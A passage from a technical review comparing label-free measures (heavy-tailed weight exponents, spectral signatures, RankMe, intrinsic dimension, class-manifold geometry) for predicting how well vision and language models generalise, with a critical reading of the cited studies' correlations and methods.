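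The free energy does better, but only after they exclude vision transformers and models with dropout, for which it fails. They suggest that a vision transformer may not divide neatly into features and a final layer, and that dropout may prevent the final layer from forming complex correlations. Both explanations are plausible, but neither exclusion was derived in advance, so the free energy could also fail for another architecture.

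For language models, the reported correlations with benchmark accuracy are −0.66 for six Pythia models and −0.77 for six Qwen3.5 models. With six models, a Spearman correlation has to reach about 0.89 in magnitude to be significant at the 5% level. Larger models in a family also tend to score higher on benchmarks, so the number of parameters is an obvious baseline.

Following single networks during training gives much stronger correlations, from 0.93 to 0.99. However, Wilson and colleagues set λ for these curves using the epoch with the lowest test error, and finding that epoch requires labelled test data. For image classifiers, the λ that needs no labels gave very poor correlations, so developers cannot yet use the method to decide when to stop training these models.

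### Borrowing scores from similar models

In *Spectral Signatures of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) keep the exponents of all the layers instead of averaging them. A typical language model has seven kinds of weight matrix in each layer, so a 32-layer model has a signature of 7 × 32 values of α. To compare two models, they compute the rank correlation between the models' α values across the layers for each kind of matrix, then average the seven correlations.

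They then predict a model's benchmark score from the three most similar models whose scores are known. The prediction is the average of those three scores, each weighted by the inverse of that model's distance, where distance is one minus similarity. Suppose the three models are at distances 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04 and scored 60, 58 and 50. Their scores get weights of 100, 50 and 25, so the predicted score is (100 × 60 + 50 × 58 + 25 × 50)/175 = 58.

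Zhang and colleagues collected 499 open models with 19 million to 70 billion parameters. They split the models at random 100 times, each time using the known scores of 249 models to predict the scores of the other 250. The table compares the average errors of this weights-only method with those of two methods that run the models on text and use their activations.

| Benchmark | Subject | Signature | EmbedLLM | LLMDNA |
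|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | Science questions | 2.27 | 1.61 | 7.12 |
| HellaSwag | Common sense | 3.25 | 3.50 | 11.65 |
| MMLU | General knowledge | 1.95 | 3.14 | 6.78 |
| TruthfulQA | Common misconceptions | 2.99 | 1.96 | 3.43 |

These errors are small. For a model with a true accuracy of 60%, an average error of 1.95 points is about what you would get by testing it on 400 labelled questions. The signature is also quick to compute, taking 337 seconds for a model with 7 billion parameters, against 2,633 for EmbedLLM. But the method still needs labels, because someone must first test the other 249 models on the same benchmark, and a new benchmark has no such results yet.

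The results also do not support the claim that heavy tails indicate quality, because the similarity depends only on how a model's layers rank by α. If every α in a model doubled, its signature would match the same neighbours and the forecast would be the same.

The signature might instead identify a model's family. Developers often make new models by training an existing one further, and the descendants tend to have similar scores. Zhang and colleagues used the signature to match 128 models to eight base models, and 126 of the matches were correct. Fine-tuned versions of Llama-2-7B had similarities of 0.97 or more to the original. In a random split, many test models will have close relatives among the 249, so the method could do well by finding a relative and copying its score.

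An experiment with noise supports the same conclusion. Zhang and colleagues added random numbers to all the weights of Llama-2-7B, with a standard deviation as large as that of the weights. The noisy model's similarity to the original stayed at about 0.97. They count this as robustness, which is right if the goal is to trace a model's origin. But noise that large would almost certainly ruin the model's answers, and the forecast would barely change.

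They did test whether the forecasts track quality within families. Among fine-tuned versions of two Llama models that had gained more than five points over their base, forecasts and true scores had a significant rank correlation in seven of eight cases. The exception was MMLU for Llama-2-13B (*p* = 0.83). So the signature reflects more than the base model, but it may still reflect relatedness rather than quality, because models with similar further training also form clusters. Leaving out whole families, as Corneanu and colleagues left out whole datasets, would be a better test, as would comparing the forecasts with the average score of other models from the same base.

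### Monitoring training with α

Developers can also use α to look for problems during training, but researchers disagree about how to interpret it. Martin and colleagues regard layers with a large α as under-trained, whereas Zhang and colleagues describe them as over-trained.

In *Benchmark Shadows*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained language models with 0.6 billion parameters and tracked the share of weight matrices with an α between 2 and 6, a range they associate with healthy training. On the same varied data, the share ended at 78.6% when the learning rate decayed quickly and at 61.2% when it stayed high. A third model spent the first half of its training on a tenth of the usual data for that phase, repeated ten times. After 20,000 steps, well within that phase, its share was 79.9%, against 81.7% for the model with varied data. The share thus responded strongly to the learning rate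 but hardly at all to a drastic loss of variety in the data, even though the loss of variety seems more likely to harm generalisation.

### Training a network to have heavy tails

If heavy tails cause good generalisation, encouraging them should improve a network. Xiao, Li and colleagues tried this in *Heavy-Tailed Regularization of Weight Matrices in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) by adding weighted alpha to the training loss, so that training reduced the measure along with the error. They also tried related penalties, including one on the stable rank, which is the sum of a layer's eigenvalues divided by the largest.

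In small fully connected networks, all these penalties gave higher test accuracy than training without a penalty, both on handwritten Japanese characters (KMNIST) and on CIFAR-10. A penalty derived from the expected distribution of the largest eigenvalue gave the highest accuracy on KMNIST, and a version of stable rank did so on CIFAR-10, so weighted alpha was not the best on either dataset. For scale, ordinary weight decay raised accuracy on KMNIST only from 89.19% to 89.44%.

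Xiao and colleagues warn that penalising weighted alpha throughout training over-regularises the network, so they also use penalties that fade out after the early epochs or switch off once weighted alpha falls below a threshold. This fits the later theory of Wilson and colleagues, in which tails can be too heavy. The lowest attainable weighted alpha is therefore not the best, although a score that ranks models by it has to treat lower values as better.

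Training can also lower weighted alpha without making any tail heavier, by rescaling two consecutive layers of a ReLU network in a way that leaves its outputs unchanged. In the two-layer example, if the weights of layer 1 grow tenfold and those of layer 2 shrink tenfold, the eigenvalues of layer 1 become 100 times as large and those of layer 2 100 times as small, while both exponents stay the same. The contributions become 2.5 × 3.6 = 9.0 and 4.0 × 0.3 = 1.2, and the score, which is their average, drops from 6.6 to 5.1. Each further factor of 10 lowers the score by another 1.5, without limit, so a penalty on the score pushes training towards this rescaling.

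The higher accuracy in Xiao and colleagues' experiments therefore shows that the penalty can help training, perhaps partly by keeping the weights small, as weight decay does. It doesn't show that weighted alpha can still rank networks trained to reduce it. Testing that would require training many networks with the penalty at different strengths and checking the ranking against labelled test data. The current ResNet weights give reason to doubt that the ranking would hold, because their correlation nearly vanished after developers improved their training methods, even though they weren't targeting α.

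## Label-free scores compared across 260 vision models

Besides examining a downloaded model's weights, someone with unlabelled images can run the model on them and measure the shape of the resulting cloud of representations. Many scores of this kind come from research on self-supervised learning, in which a network learns from unlabelled images, for example by giving similar representations to two altered copies of the same photograph. Such a network has no classes, so it has no test accuracy of its own. Researchers usually judge it by training a linear probe, which needs labels for every new task, so a reliable label-free score would save them work.

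Researchers had tested most of these scores on a narrow range of models. Arputharaj and colleagues compared seven of the scores on the same 260 image models.

### Scores from the eigenvalues

Four of the seven scores use only the eigenvalues of the cloud's covariance matrix.

RankMe, from Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues (2022), in *RankMe*, estimates how many directions the cloud really uses. One takes the square roots of the eigenvalues, which are proportional to the singular values of the centred matrix of representations, and divides each by their sum to get shares *p*ᵢ. Then

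RankMe = exp(−Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ).

The expression in brackets is the entropy of the shares. Suppose the eigenvalues are 144, 36, 16 and 9. Their square roots are 12, 6, 4 and 3, so the shares are 0.48, 0.24, 0.16 and 0.12. The entropy is then 1.24, and RankMe is 3.46. RankMe would be 4 if the four eigenvalues were equal, and 1 if all the variance were in one direction.

NE-Sum is the sum of the eigenvalues divided by the largest eigenvalue. This ratio was 1.25, 2 and 1 for the three small networks with two activations. It comes from *Exploring the Gap between Collapsed & Whitened Features in Self-Supervised Learning* (He and Ozay, 2022), which treats collapsed and perfectly even representations as opposite ends of a scale.

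α-ReQ, from Agrawal, Mondal and colleagues (2022), in *α-ReQ*, measures how fast the eigenvalues fall. If the *i*-th largest eigenvalue is proportional to *i*^(−α), a plot of the logarithm of the eigenvalues against the logarithm of their rank is a straight line with slope −α. This α is not the exponent that WeightWatcher computes from the weights, and the two run in opposite directions: a few dominant eigenvalues give a high α here and a low one there.

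The condition number is the largest singular value divided by the smallest one above zero.

| Eigenvalues | α | RankMe | NE-Sum | Condition number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 1 |
| 12, 6, 4, 3 | 1 | 3.86 | 2.08 | 2 |
| 144, 36, 16, 9 | 2 | 3.46 | 1.42 | 4 |

RankMe hardly changes between the first two rows, while NE-Sum falls by almost half. Arputharaj and colleagues saw the same difference in simulated lists of 100 to 5,000 eigenvalues. Which row is best also depends on the score. RankMe and NE-Sum are highest for the flat list, but Agrawal and colleagues consider an α close to 1 ideal, which favours the second row.

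### Scores from distances between images

Self-Cluster measures how far the representations bunch together. Tsitsulin, Munkhoeva and Perozzi (2023), in *Unsupervised Embedding Quality Evaluation*, first scale every representation to length 1, which places all of them on a sphere. They then compare the similarity of all pairs with what one would expect from points spread evenly over that sphere. Let *Q* be the sum of the squared cosines between all *N* × *N* pairs of representations with *d* activations. Evenly spread points give *Q*₀ = *N* + *N*(*N* − 1)/*d* on average, identical points give *N*², and

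Self-Cluster = (*Q* − *Q*₀)/(*N*² − *Q*₀).

(The published formula leaves out the square, but its expected and maximum values require it.) For the points (3, 1), (1, 3), (−3, −1) and (−1, −3), *Q* is 10.88 and *Q*₀ is 10, so Self-Cluster is 0.88/6 = 0.15. If all four points lie on one line through the origin, Self-Cluster is 1. A sixth score, diffusion spectral entropy, almost exactly reverses Self-Cluster's ranking, with a rank correlation of about −0.999.

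The last score is intrinsic dimension, the number of coordinates needed to describe the cloud locally. A rolled-up sheet of paper extends in three directions, so its covariance matrix has three sizeable eigenvalues, but two coordinates are enough to locate a point on it.

Facco, d'Errico and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information*, estimate this number from two distances per point: *r*₁ to its nearest neighbour and *r*₂ to its second nearest. If the density of points is about constant over such short distances, the nearest neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere in the ball of radius *r*₂. Halving the radius of a *d*-dimensional ball divides its volume by 2^*d*, so the ratio μ = *r*₂/*r*₁ exceeds 2 with probability 2^(−*d*). That is half of all points in one dimension but only about one in a thousand in ten dimensions.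 Ratios close to 1 therefore indicate a high dimension. The maximum-likelihood estimate from *N* points is

*d* = *N* / Σ ln μᵢ.

Ratios of 1.1, 1.2, 1.5 and 2, for example, have logarithms that add up to 1.38, which gives a dimension of 2.9.

Facco and colleagues instead fit a line to the distribution of the ratios, after discarding the highest tenth. With 2,500 points, they estimated a dimension of 13.91 for a 14-dimensional cube and 2.01 for a rolled-up sheet. But the estimate depends on the number of points. When they added slight noise in 20 directions to a flat sheet, they still got a dimension of 2 with about 1,000 points. With many more points, the estimate rose because the nearest neighbours were close enough together for the noise to matter.

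It is also uncertain whether the estimate measures dimension at all in neural networks. *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle* (2026) cites a proof by Schulte and Rügamer that a layer cannot raise the true dimension of its input if there is a limit to how much the layer stretches distances. Yet nearest-neighbour estimates often rise through the early layers of a network, which can happen because the ratios between distances change. The estimate can still predict accuracy, but the prediction is harder to explain.

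### The models and the two probes

The 260 models include 64 ResNets, 63 RegNets, 55 vision transformers and 52 ConvNeXts. Of the total, 209 learned from labelled images, 32 from unlabelled images and 19 from both. Arputharaj and colleagues took the representations from the end of each model, before any classifier, and computed the scores separately for each dataset. The scores therefore use unlabelled target data.

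The main test uses six datasets: CIFAR-100 and ImageNet (everyday objects), Flowers-102 and Food-101 (finer categories), Places-365 (scenes), and EuroSAT (satellite images). ImageNet is a special case because most of the models were trained on it.

Arputharaj and colleagues measured accuracy with two probes. The first is a linear probe that they could calculate in one step:

**W** = (**X**ᵀ**X** + λ**I**)⁻¹**X**ᵀ**Y**.

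Each row of **X** is the representation of a training image, scaled to length 1, and the same row of **Y** has a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. The constant λ is 0.001, and **I** is the identity matrix. For a new image, the probe predicts the class with the largest output. The second probe predicts the label of the most similar training image.

The collection contains many near-copies, such as more than a dozen versions of ResNet-50 with different training recipes. Treating them as independent would make the correlations look more certain than they are. Arputharaj and colleagues therefore estimated the uncertainty by grouping models with the same base architecture, number of activations and type of training, and drawing whole groups at random 1,000 times. They also corrected for the number of correlations tested, since among dozens of tests a few will look significant by chance.

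### All models together

The table shows Spearman correlations with the accuracy of the linear probe.

| Dataset | RankMe | NE-Sum | α | Self-Cluster | Intrinsic dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 0.24 | 0.23 | −0.02 | −0.18 | −0.60 |
| ImageNet | 0.22 | 0.10 | −0.12 | −0.09 | −0.63 |
| Food-101 | 0.38 | 0.41 | −0.03 | −0.30 | −0.37 |
| Flowers-102 | 0.09 | 0.41 | 0.32 | −0.26 | −0.76 |
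| Places-365 | 0.46 | 0.30 | −0.18 | −0.27 | −0.18 |
| EuroSAT | 0.42 | −0.26 | 0.30 | 0.09 | −0.21 |

Intrinsic dimension is the only score that correlates significantly with accuracy on all six datasets. The correlation is always negative, so models with a lower intrinsic dimension tend to be more accurate. Ansuini and colleagues, who introduced the score for neural networks, also found that a low value in the last hidden layer goes with high test accuracy. Measurements on the representations of single classes, however, have given the opposite sign. The strength of the correlation varies a lot across the datasets. If both quantities are roughly normally distributed, a correlation of −0.76 means ordering about 78% of pairs of models correctly, while −0.18 means only 56%, compared with 50% by chance.

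Accuracy rises with RankMe and falls with intrinsic dimension. Both count directions, but RankMe counts them across the whole cloud of points, while the nearest-neighbour estimate of intrinsic dimension counts them within small neighbourhoods. A good model could spread its classes over many directions, which raises RankMe, while images of the same class differ in only a few ways, which lowers intrinsic dimension.

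Tsitsulin and colleagues had already compared several scores on more than 1,000 ImageNet models and found that NE-Sum and Self-Cluster correlated significantly with accuracy, while RankMe did not. The 260 models give nearly the reverse result on ImageNet, with a weak but significant correlation for RankMe and none for the other two. The two collections contain different models, and the earlier study did not separate its models by architecture or training.

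### An ideal exponent

Agrawal and colleagues had strong reasons to expect α to indicate how well a model generalises. In recordings from the visual cortex of mice and monkeys, the eigenvalues fall with an exponent close to 1. A theorem about infinite-dimensional linear regression also identifies α = 1 as the value at which a model can fit noisy data and still generalise. For finite networks, they proved that a high α slows the training of a linear probe and that a low α raises an upper bound on its error.

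In their experiments on STL10, a dataset of everyday objects, α had a correlation of −0.922 with probe accuracy. They concluded that the relation holds whatever the architecture or type of training. However, the correlation compares representations from different layers of nine networks. Later layers support more accurate probes, so any number that changes steadily with depth would correlate strongly with accuracy. (They report −0.922 both for α above 1 and for α below 1. Below 1 the theory requires a positive correlation between α and accuracy, so one of the signs may be a misprint.)

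Arputharaj and colleagues compared only final representations and did not find the relation. On STL10 itself, the correlation for models with an α of at least 1 was 0.20, which is weak and has the wrong sign. If 1 were ideal, accuracy should fall with distance from 1. Instead, accuracy tended to rise with distance on ImageNet (correlation 0.25), Flowers-102 (0.32) and EuroSAT (0.30), and there was no significant correlation on the other three main datasets.

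The result also depends on which eigenvalues are used to fit the line. Arputharaj and colleagues left out the first few and the last tenth. When they stopped at the middle of the list instead, the correlation between α and accuracy on Flowers-102 changed from 0.32 to −0.29, both significant. They found no theoretical reason to prefer one range over the other. WeightWatcher's exponent also depends on the range chosen.

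### RankMe, architecture and width

The argument for RankMe starts from the fact that a linear probe can combine the directions in a representation but cannot create new ones. A collapsed representation therefore limits how many classes the probe can separate. Garrido and colleagues emphasise that a high rank is necessary but not sufficient for good accuracy.

The test covered 110 models that shared the ResNet-50 architecture and were trained with five self-supervised methods. Choosing settings such as the learning rate with RankMe produced models that were, on average, less than half a percentage point less accurate on ImageNet than those chosen with ImageNet labels. α-ReQ was less reliable. In one comparison, choosing the learning rate with α-ReQ gave an accuracy of 36.2%, against 59.7% with RankMe.

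Two conditions of this success are missing from the larger study. Garrido and colleagues computed RankMe on the output of the projector, a small extra network that developers attach during training and usually remove before publication, so Arputharaj and colleagues had to use the representations that feed into it. Garrido and colleagues also warned against using RankMe to compare models trained by different methods, because accuracy depends on more than rank. The weak pooled correlations support that warning and don't contradict the original result.

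Grouping the models changes the picture considerably. These are the correlations for CIFAR-100, where "width" is the number of activations in the representation.

| Models | RankMe | RankMe ÷ width | NE-Sum | Self-Cluster | Intrinsic dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.24 | −0.14 | 0.23 | −0.18 | −0.60 |
| ConvNeXt | 0.82 | 0.27 | −0.20 | 0.13 | −0.81 |
| RegNet | 0.90 | −0.54 | 0.47 | −0.33 | −0.56 |
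| ResNet | 0.84 | −0.42 | 0.53 | −0.76 | −0.06 |
| Vision transformer | 0.60 | 0.11 | 0.48 | −0.14 | −0.56 |
| Width up to 520 | −0.28 | −0.29 | −0.10 | 0.34 | −0.68 |
| Width 521–960 | −0.03 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.02 | −0.42 |
| Width 961–1,792 | −0.05 | 0.05 | 0.15 | −0.58 | −0.80 |
| Width above 1,792 | 0.51 | −0.24 | 0.18 | −0.04 | −0.66 |

Within each architecture, RankMe has a correlation of 0.60 or more. Across all six datasets, the correlation is significant in 23 of 24 combinations of architecture and dataset. Pooling the architectures had hidden this trend, as in Simpson's paradox. Arputharaj and colleagues conclude that nobody should use these scores to rank models across architectures.

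The rows for width suggest that a high correlation between RankMe and accuracy among ResNets could largely reflect the difference between small and large models. RankMe cannot exceed the number of activations, so wider representations usually have a higher RankMe. Within an architecture, wider models are often larger and more accurate too. Most of the ResNets have a width of either 512 or 2,048, and the narrow ones are small versions such as ResNet-18.

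When models are grouped by width, the correlation on CIFAR-100 disappears in three of the four groups. The fourth group has no upper limit, and its widths still range from 1,920 to 4,920. Dividing RankMe by width also removes the strong positive correlations within architectures. Comparing widths might work as well as RankMe for choosing among ResNets, although Arputharaj and colleagues do not report how well width alone predicts accuracy.

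### Where intrinsic dimension fails

Intrinsic dimension does much better among models of similar width, with correlations between −0.42 and −0.80 on CIFAR-100. Model size does not fully explain the correlation either. After Arputharaj and colleagues adjusted for the number of weights, it was still −0.43 on CIFAR-100, −0.67 on ImageNet and −0.66 on Flowers-102, but it fell to −0.21 on Food-101 and almost to zero (−0.02) on Places-365.

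But the score fails for ResNets. The correlation is only −0.06 on CIFAR-100 and is also insignificant on Food-101, Places-365 and EuroSAT. ResNets are convolutional networks, the broad family that Ansuini and colleagues studied, so the failure isn't limited to models very different from those in the original evidence. The score also fails with the nearest-neighbour probe (−0.16 on CIFAR-100), so the linear probe cannot be the cause.

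Noise in the estimate is probably not the main cause. When Arputharaj and colleagues split each dataset into batches, the estimate typically varied by about 8% between batches, which they consider small compared with the differences between models. They also note that the score works best where the classes are clearly distinct objects. Photographs of a kitchen and a dining room may show many of the same things, so it is less obvious that a good representation should place scenes in simple, separate clusters.

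### Learning with and without labels

Self-Cluster's correlation with linear-probe accuracy depends strongly on how the models were trained. Among the 32 self-supervised models, it is between −0.63 and −0.91 on five of the six datasets and −0.25 on EuroSAT. Among the 209 supervised models, it is close to zero and statistically insignificant on all six.

Many self-supervised methods spread representations over the sphere, because a network could otherwise satisfy its training objective by giving every image the same representation. For these methods, low clustering shows that training has avoided this failure. Ordinary supervised training instead rewards a network for separating the classes, which does not require evenly spread representations. Many supervised vision transformers have a Self-Cluster value close to 1 regardless of their accuracy, which explains why the score fails for transformers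 as a group.

NE-Sum shows a similar pattern. Its correlation is positive and significant on all six datasets for self-supervised models, but for supervised models it is significant on only three, and negative on one of those. Intrinsic dimension depends less on the type of training. For self-supervised models it does well on every dataset except EuroSAT, where its correlation is positive (0.28) but not significant. All these figures are rather uncertain because there are only 32 self-supervised models, many of them versions of the same few systems.

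The choice of probe matters almost as much. When Arputharaj and colleagues used the nearest-neighbour probe, Self-Cluster's correlation among supervised models became significant on every dataset, ranging from −0.40 to −0.52. For vision transformers on CIFAR-100, it went from −0.14 to −0.89. Self-Cluster and the nearest-neighbour probe both use the cosines between pairs of images, so their agreement is not surprising. A low Self-Cluster value can therefore suggest that a model will be good at finding similar images, without being much help in predicting how well a linear classifier would do.

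### The condition number and the solver

The condition number's correlation with accuracy depended on the probe. With the linear probe, the correlation was positive on CIFAR-100 (0.33), Food-101 (0.27), Places-365 (0.37) and EuroSAT (0.55). With the nearest-neighbour probe, it fell to 0.04 or less on the first three datasets and to 0.33 on EuroSAT.

Arputharaj and colleagues attribute the difference to the way they calculated the linear probe. The formula for **W** contains the inverse of **X**ᵀ**X**, so it divides by the variance along each direction. If a chance fluctuation adds 0.1 to the covariance between a label and a direction with variance 100, the weight for that direction changes by 0.001. If the variance is 0.01, the weight changes by 10, although the constant λ reduces such large changes. The condition number measures how unequal the variances are, and this inequality can affect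 the calculated probe even when the representation contains the same information about the classes. The nearest-neighbour probe does not invert a matrix, so this effect cannot occur.

This explains why the condition number should matter for one probe and not the other, but the sign of the correlation is puzzling. A high condition number makes the calculation less stable and should lower accuracy, yet the more accurate models had higher condition numbers. Arputharaj and colleagues also trained linear probes step by step on a subset of the models, without inverting a matrix, and the correlation on CIFAR-100 was still 0.35, so the one-step formula is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Width may contribute, because the condition number tends to rise with it and a wider representation gives any linear probe more activations to combine. In either case, the correlation seems to come largely from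 using a linear probe, so treating a high condition number as a sign of a good representation would be a mistake.

### Labels behind the label-free scores

Every correlation in this comparison required labelled data, as did those in the original experiments with RankMe and α-ReQ. Without labels, nobody would know whether a high score is good or bad.

NE-Sum is the clearest case of a score whose correlation with accuracy changes sign between datasets. Among the 52 ConvNeXts, its correlation with linear-probe accuracy is 0.80 on Flowers-102 and −0.64 on EuroSAT. Someone who preferred models with a high NE-Sum because of the Flowers-102 result would tend to pick the worse models for EuroSAT's satellite images, and couldn't detect the mistake from the score alone.

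New scores need the same checks. *Topological Metric for Unsupervised Embedding Quality Evaluation* (2025) measures a cloud of representations with persistent homology, the method that Corneanu and colleagues applied to correlated units. Its score was one of the two best label-free scores on financial data, user behaviour and recommendations, ahead of RankMe and α-ReQ, but it has not yet been tested on images.

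The 260-model study also reports rank correlations but not regret, so someone choosing a model cannot tell how much accuracy they would lose by taking the one with the lowest intrinsic dimension. Nor does it compare the scores with source accuracy. Nearly all of the 209 supervised models were trained to classify ImageNet, so their accuracy on it would be an easy baseline for the other five datasets.

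## Forecasting transfer to new classes from the geometry of representations

The 260-model study measured representations of the target images. Chou and colleagues measure only representations of the source images, and ask whether the geometry of these representations forecasts accuracy on classes the network has never seen. They also compare the forecast with source accuracy, which developers usually use to choose a network to reuse on a new task.

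They find that networks that represent each source class in fewer dimensions tend to do worse on new classes. This seems to contradict the 260-model study, where lower intrinsic dimension was associated with higher accuracy.

### The cloud of one class

The representations of all images of one class form a cloud, which Chou and colleagues call an object manifold. An invented example shows why the cloud's shape could matter. Two networks, each with two activations, have learned to tell flowers from cars.

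| Images | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Two roses | (5, 2), (5, 3) | (5, 0), (5, 0) |
| Two tulips | (5, −2), (5, −3) | (5, 0), (5, 0) |
| Two cars | (−5, 1), (−5, −1) | (−5, 0), (−5, 0) |

Both networks separate flowers from cars perfectly by the sign of the first activation, so their source accuracy is the same. But a linear probe can use network A's second activation to distinguish roses from tulips, while with network B it performs at chance. The spread within the flower class reveals this difference without any rose or tulip labels.

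One simple measure of this spread is the participation ratio, which is the square of the sum of the eigenvalues of a class's covariance matrix divided by the sum of their squares. Eigenvalues of 5 and 5 give 100/50 = 2, 8 and 2 give 100/68 = 1.47, and 10 and 0 give 1. Another is numerical rank, the number of eigenvalues that are at least a thousandth of the largest. Chou and colleagues average both measures over the classes.

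Neural collapse is the tendency of representations of the same class to shrink towards a single point late in training. The measure NC1 divides the variance within classes by the variance between class centres, then by the number of classes, so a lower value means more collapse. For example, suppose a layer has one activation, which is 1 and 3 for two cats and 7 and 9 for two dogs. The variance within each class is 1 and the variance of the centres (2 and 8) is 9, so NC1 is (1/9)/2, or about 0.06.

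### The critical number of neurons

Chou and colleagues' preferred measures come from a theory of how easily a linear boundary can separate two clouds of points. Suppose one replaces a representation of 2,048 activations with its projections onto *n* random directions. Two well-separated classes stay separable if *n* is large, but their projections usually overlap if *n* is small, much as two objects that stand apart can cast overlapping shadows. The critical number of neurons, *N*, is the smallest *n* at which the classes stay separable at least half the time.

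Points deep inside a cloud hardly affect whether a boundary fits between it and another cloud. The theory therefore gives more weight to the points that constrain the boundary, called anchor points, and averages over many random projections. From the anchor points it derives three quantities that determine *N*:

*N* = *P* × *D* / (Ψ × (1 + 1/*R*²)).

*P* is the number of classes. The effective dimension *D* is roughly the number of directions in which a class's anchor points vary, and the effective radius *R* is the size of this variation relative to the class's centre. The utility Ψ lies between 0 and 1. It is low when the network has compressed its classes in ways that do little to separate them, and it approaches 0 when each class collapses to a point.

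For two classes with *D* = 10, *R* = 1 and Ψ = 0.9, *N* is 20/(0.9 × 2) = 11.1. Changing one quantity at a time gives:

| Change | *N* |
|---|---|
| None | 11.1 |
| *D* falls to 5 | 5.6 |
| *R* falls to 0.5 | 4.4 |
| Ψ falls to 0.45 | 22.2 |

A low effective dimension thus makes the source classes easier to separate. Only experiments can show whether it helps or harms accuracy on new classes. The formula can't be used to work this out, because it holds by definition for whatever classes one measures.

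### Networks trained on CIFAR-10

Chou and colleagues trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 with four learning rates, four strengths of weight decay and three random seeds, giving up to 48 networks for each architecture and optimiser. All had a training accuracy above 99% and a source accuracy between 88% and 95%. The researchers then used linear probes to measure how well the frozen networks supported classification of CIFAR-100 images and, for two architectures, ImageNet photographs shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels.

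The table gives Pearson correlations with probe accuracy, taken from a conference poster by Chou and colleagues. The target dataset is CIFAR-100 except in the last two rows. AdamW is a variant of the Adam optimiser.

| Networks | Source accuracy | *D* | Ψ | Participation ratio | Numerical rank | NC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, SGD | 0.17 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.11 |
| VGG-19, SGD | −0.96 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.87 |
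| MobileNet, SGD | −0.89 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| EfficientNet-B0, SGD | −0.53 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.28 |
| DenseNet-121, SGD | −0.24 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| ResNet-18, AdamW | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.41 |
| VGG-19, AdamW | 0.41 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.24 | 0.69 | −0.50 |
| MobileNet, AdamW | 0.12 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.72 | −0.33 |
| EfficientNet-B0, AdamW | 0.51 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.20 | 0.59 | 0.05 |
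| DenseNet-121, AdamW | 0.45 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.78 | −0.27 |
| ResNet-18, SGD (ImageNet) | 0.20 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.07 |
| VGG-19, SGD (ImageNet) | −0.90 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.86 |

The poster adds four sets of deeper ResNets and shallower VGGs. Across all 16 sets, the correlation for effective dimension is between 0.62 and 0.95, and the correlation for utility is almost the same. (According to one sentence on the poster, larger values indicate failure, but the poster's correlations show the opposite.) The correlations for participation ratio and numerical rank also have the same sign throughout, though some are weak. The correlation for NC1 is positive in all 11 sets trained with SGD, where less collapse goes with better transfer, but negative in three of the five trained with AdamW.

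Chou and colleagues describe source accuracy as a weak and inconsistent predictor. "Inconsistent" is more accurate than "weak", because for VGG-19 trained with SGD its correlation of −0.96 is slightly stronger than that of effective dimension. With SGD, the correlation was negative in nine of 11 sets, so networks that were more accurate on CIFAR-10 tended to do worse on new classes. With AdamW, the correlation was positive in all five sets. Someone who checked the relation under one optimiser would therefore be misled under the other. Effective dimension avoids this problem, which is the best argument for it in the study.

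Each correlation covers a single architecture, so differences between architectures cannot produce or hide it. But it pools all the learning rates and weight decays. If strong weight decay both compresses the classes and harms transfer, effective dimension may partly be a proxy for weight decay, and 48 networks with only 16 settings provide less evidence than 48 unrelated ones. The granulated comparison that Jiang and colleagues used, which varies one setting at a time, would show how much of the correlation remains.

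Chou and colleagues apply the rule only to trained networks with similar source accuracy, because untrained networks have a very high effective dimension but generalise poorly. The best dimension must therefore lie between that of an untrained network and that of a network that has kept only what its source classes require.

### Older and newer ImageNet weights

The more practical test uses published networks. The software library PyTorch offers two sets of weights for many architectures, and the newer set has the higher ImageNet accuracy. Chou and colleagues trained linear probes for 20 such pairs on nine other datasets, covering pets, flowers, food, wild species, scenes, cars, textures, aircraft and skin lesions.

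To estimate effective dimension and utility, they drew two ImageNet classes at random with 50 images each, and repeated this 100 times. If both measures were higher for one set of weights by more than the combined standard errors, they predicted that set would transfer better. Otherwise they made no prediction.

They report 92 correct predictions out of 126, or 73%, compared with 37% for predictions based on source accuracy. They write that 15 pairs have a prediction, but the paper's table lists only 14, which at nine predictions each gives the total of 126. The poster includes the missing pair, a ResNeXt, with five of nine predictions correct. Adding it would bring the total to 97 out of 135, or 72%.

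The 37% appears to cover all 20 pairs, since 37.22% is 67 out of 180. Source accuracy is right in only 40 of the 126 comparisons in the table (32%), so it does even worse on a like-for-like comparison. The count by architecture below also includes, for comparison, the rule of always taking the older weights.

| Pairs | Comparisons | *D* and Ψ right | Source accuracy right | Older weights better |
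|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight RegNets | 72 | 58 | 14 | 58 |
| MobileNet and ResNet-152 | 18 | 14 | 4 | 14 |
| Wide ResNet-50 | 9 | 8 | 8 | 1 |
| Three vision transformers | 27 | 12 | 14 | 12 |
| All 14 | 126 | 92 | 40 | 85 |

(One comparison is a tie. The row that the paper labels RegNet_Y 8GF has the ImageNet accuracies that PyTorch's *Models and pre-trained weights* lists for RegNet_X 8GF, but it is a RegNet in either case.)

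Always taking the older weights gives 85 correct answers without measuring anything. The geometric rule makes the same choice for 13 of the 14 pairs, so its entire lead of seven comes from the Wide ResNet.

The CIFAR-10 experiments had already given some reason to prefer the older weights. Under SGD, higher source accuracy usually went with worse transfer, and the recipe behind most of the newer weights uses SGD.

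### One training recipe behind many pairs

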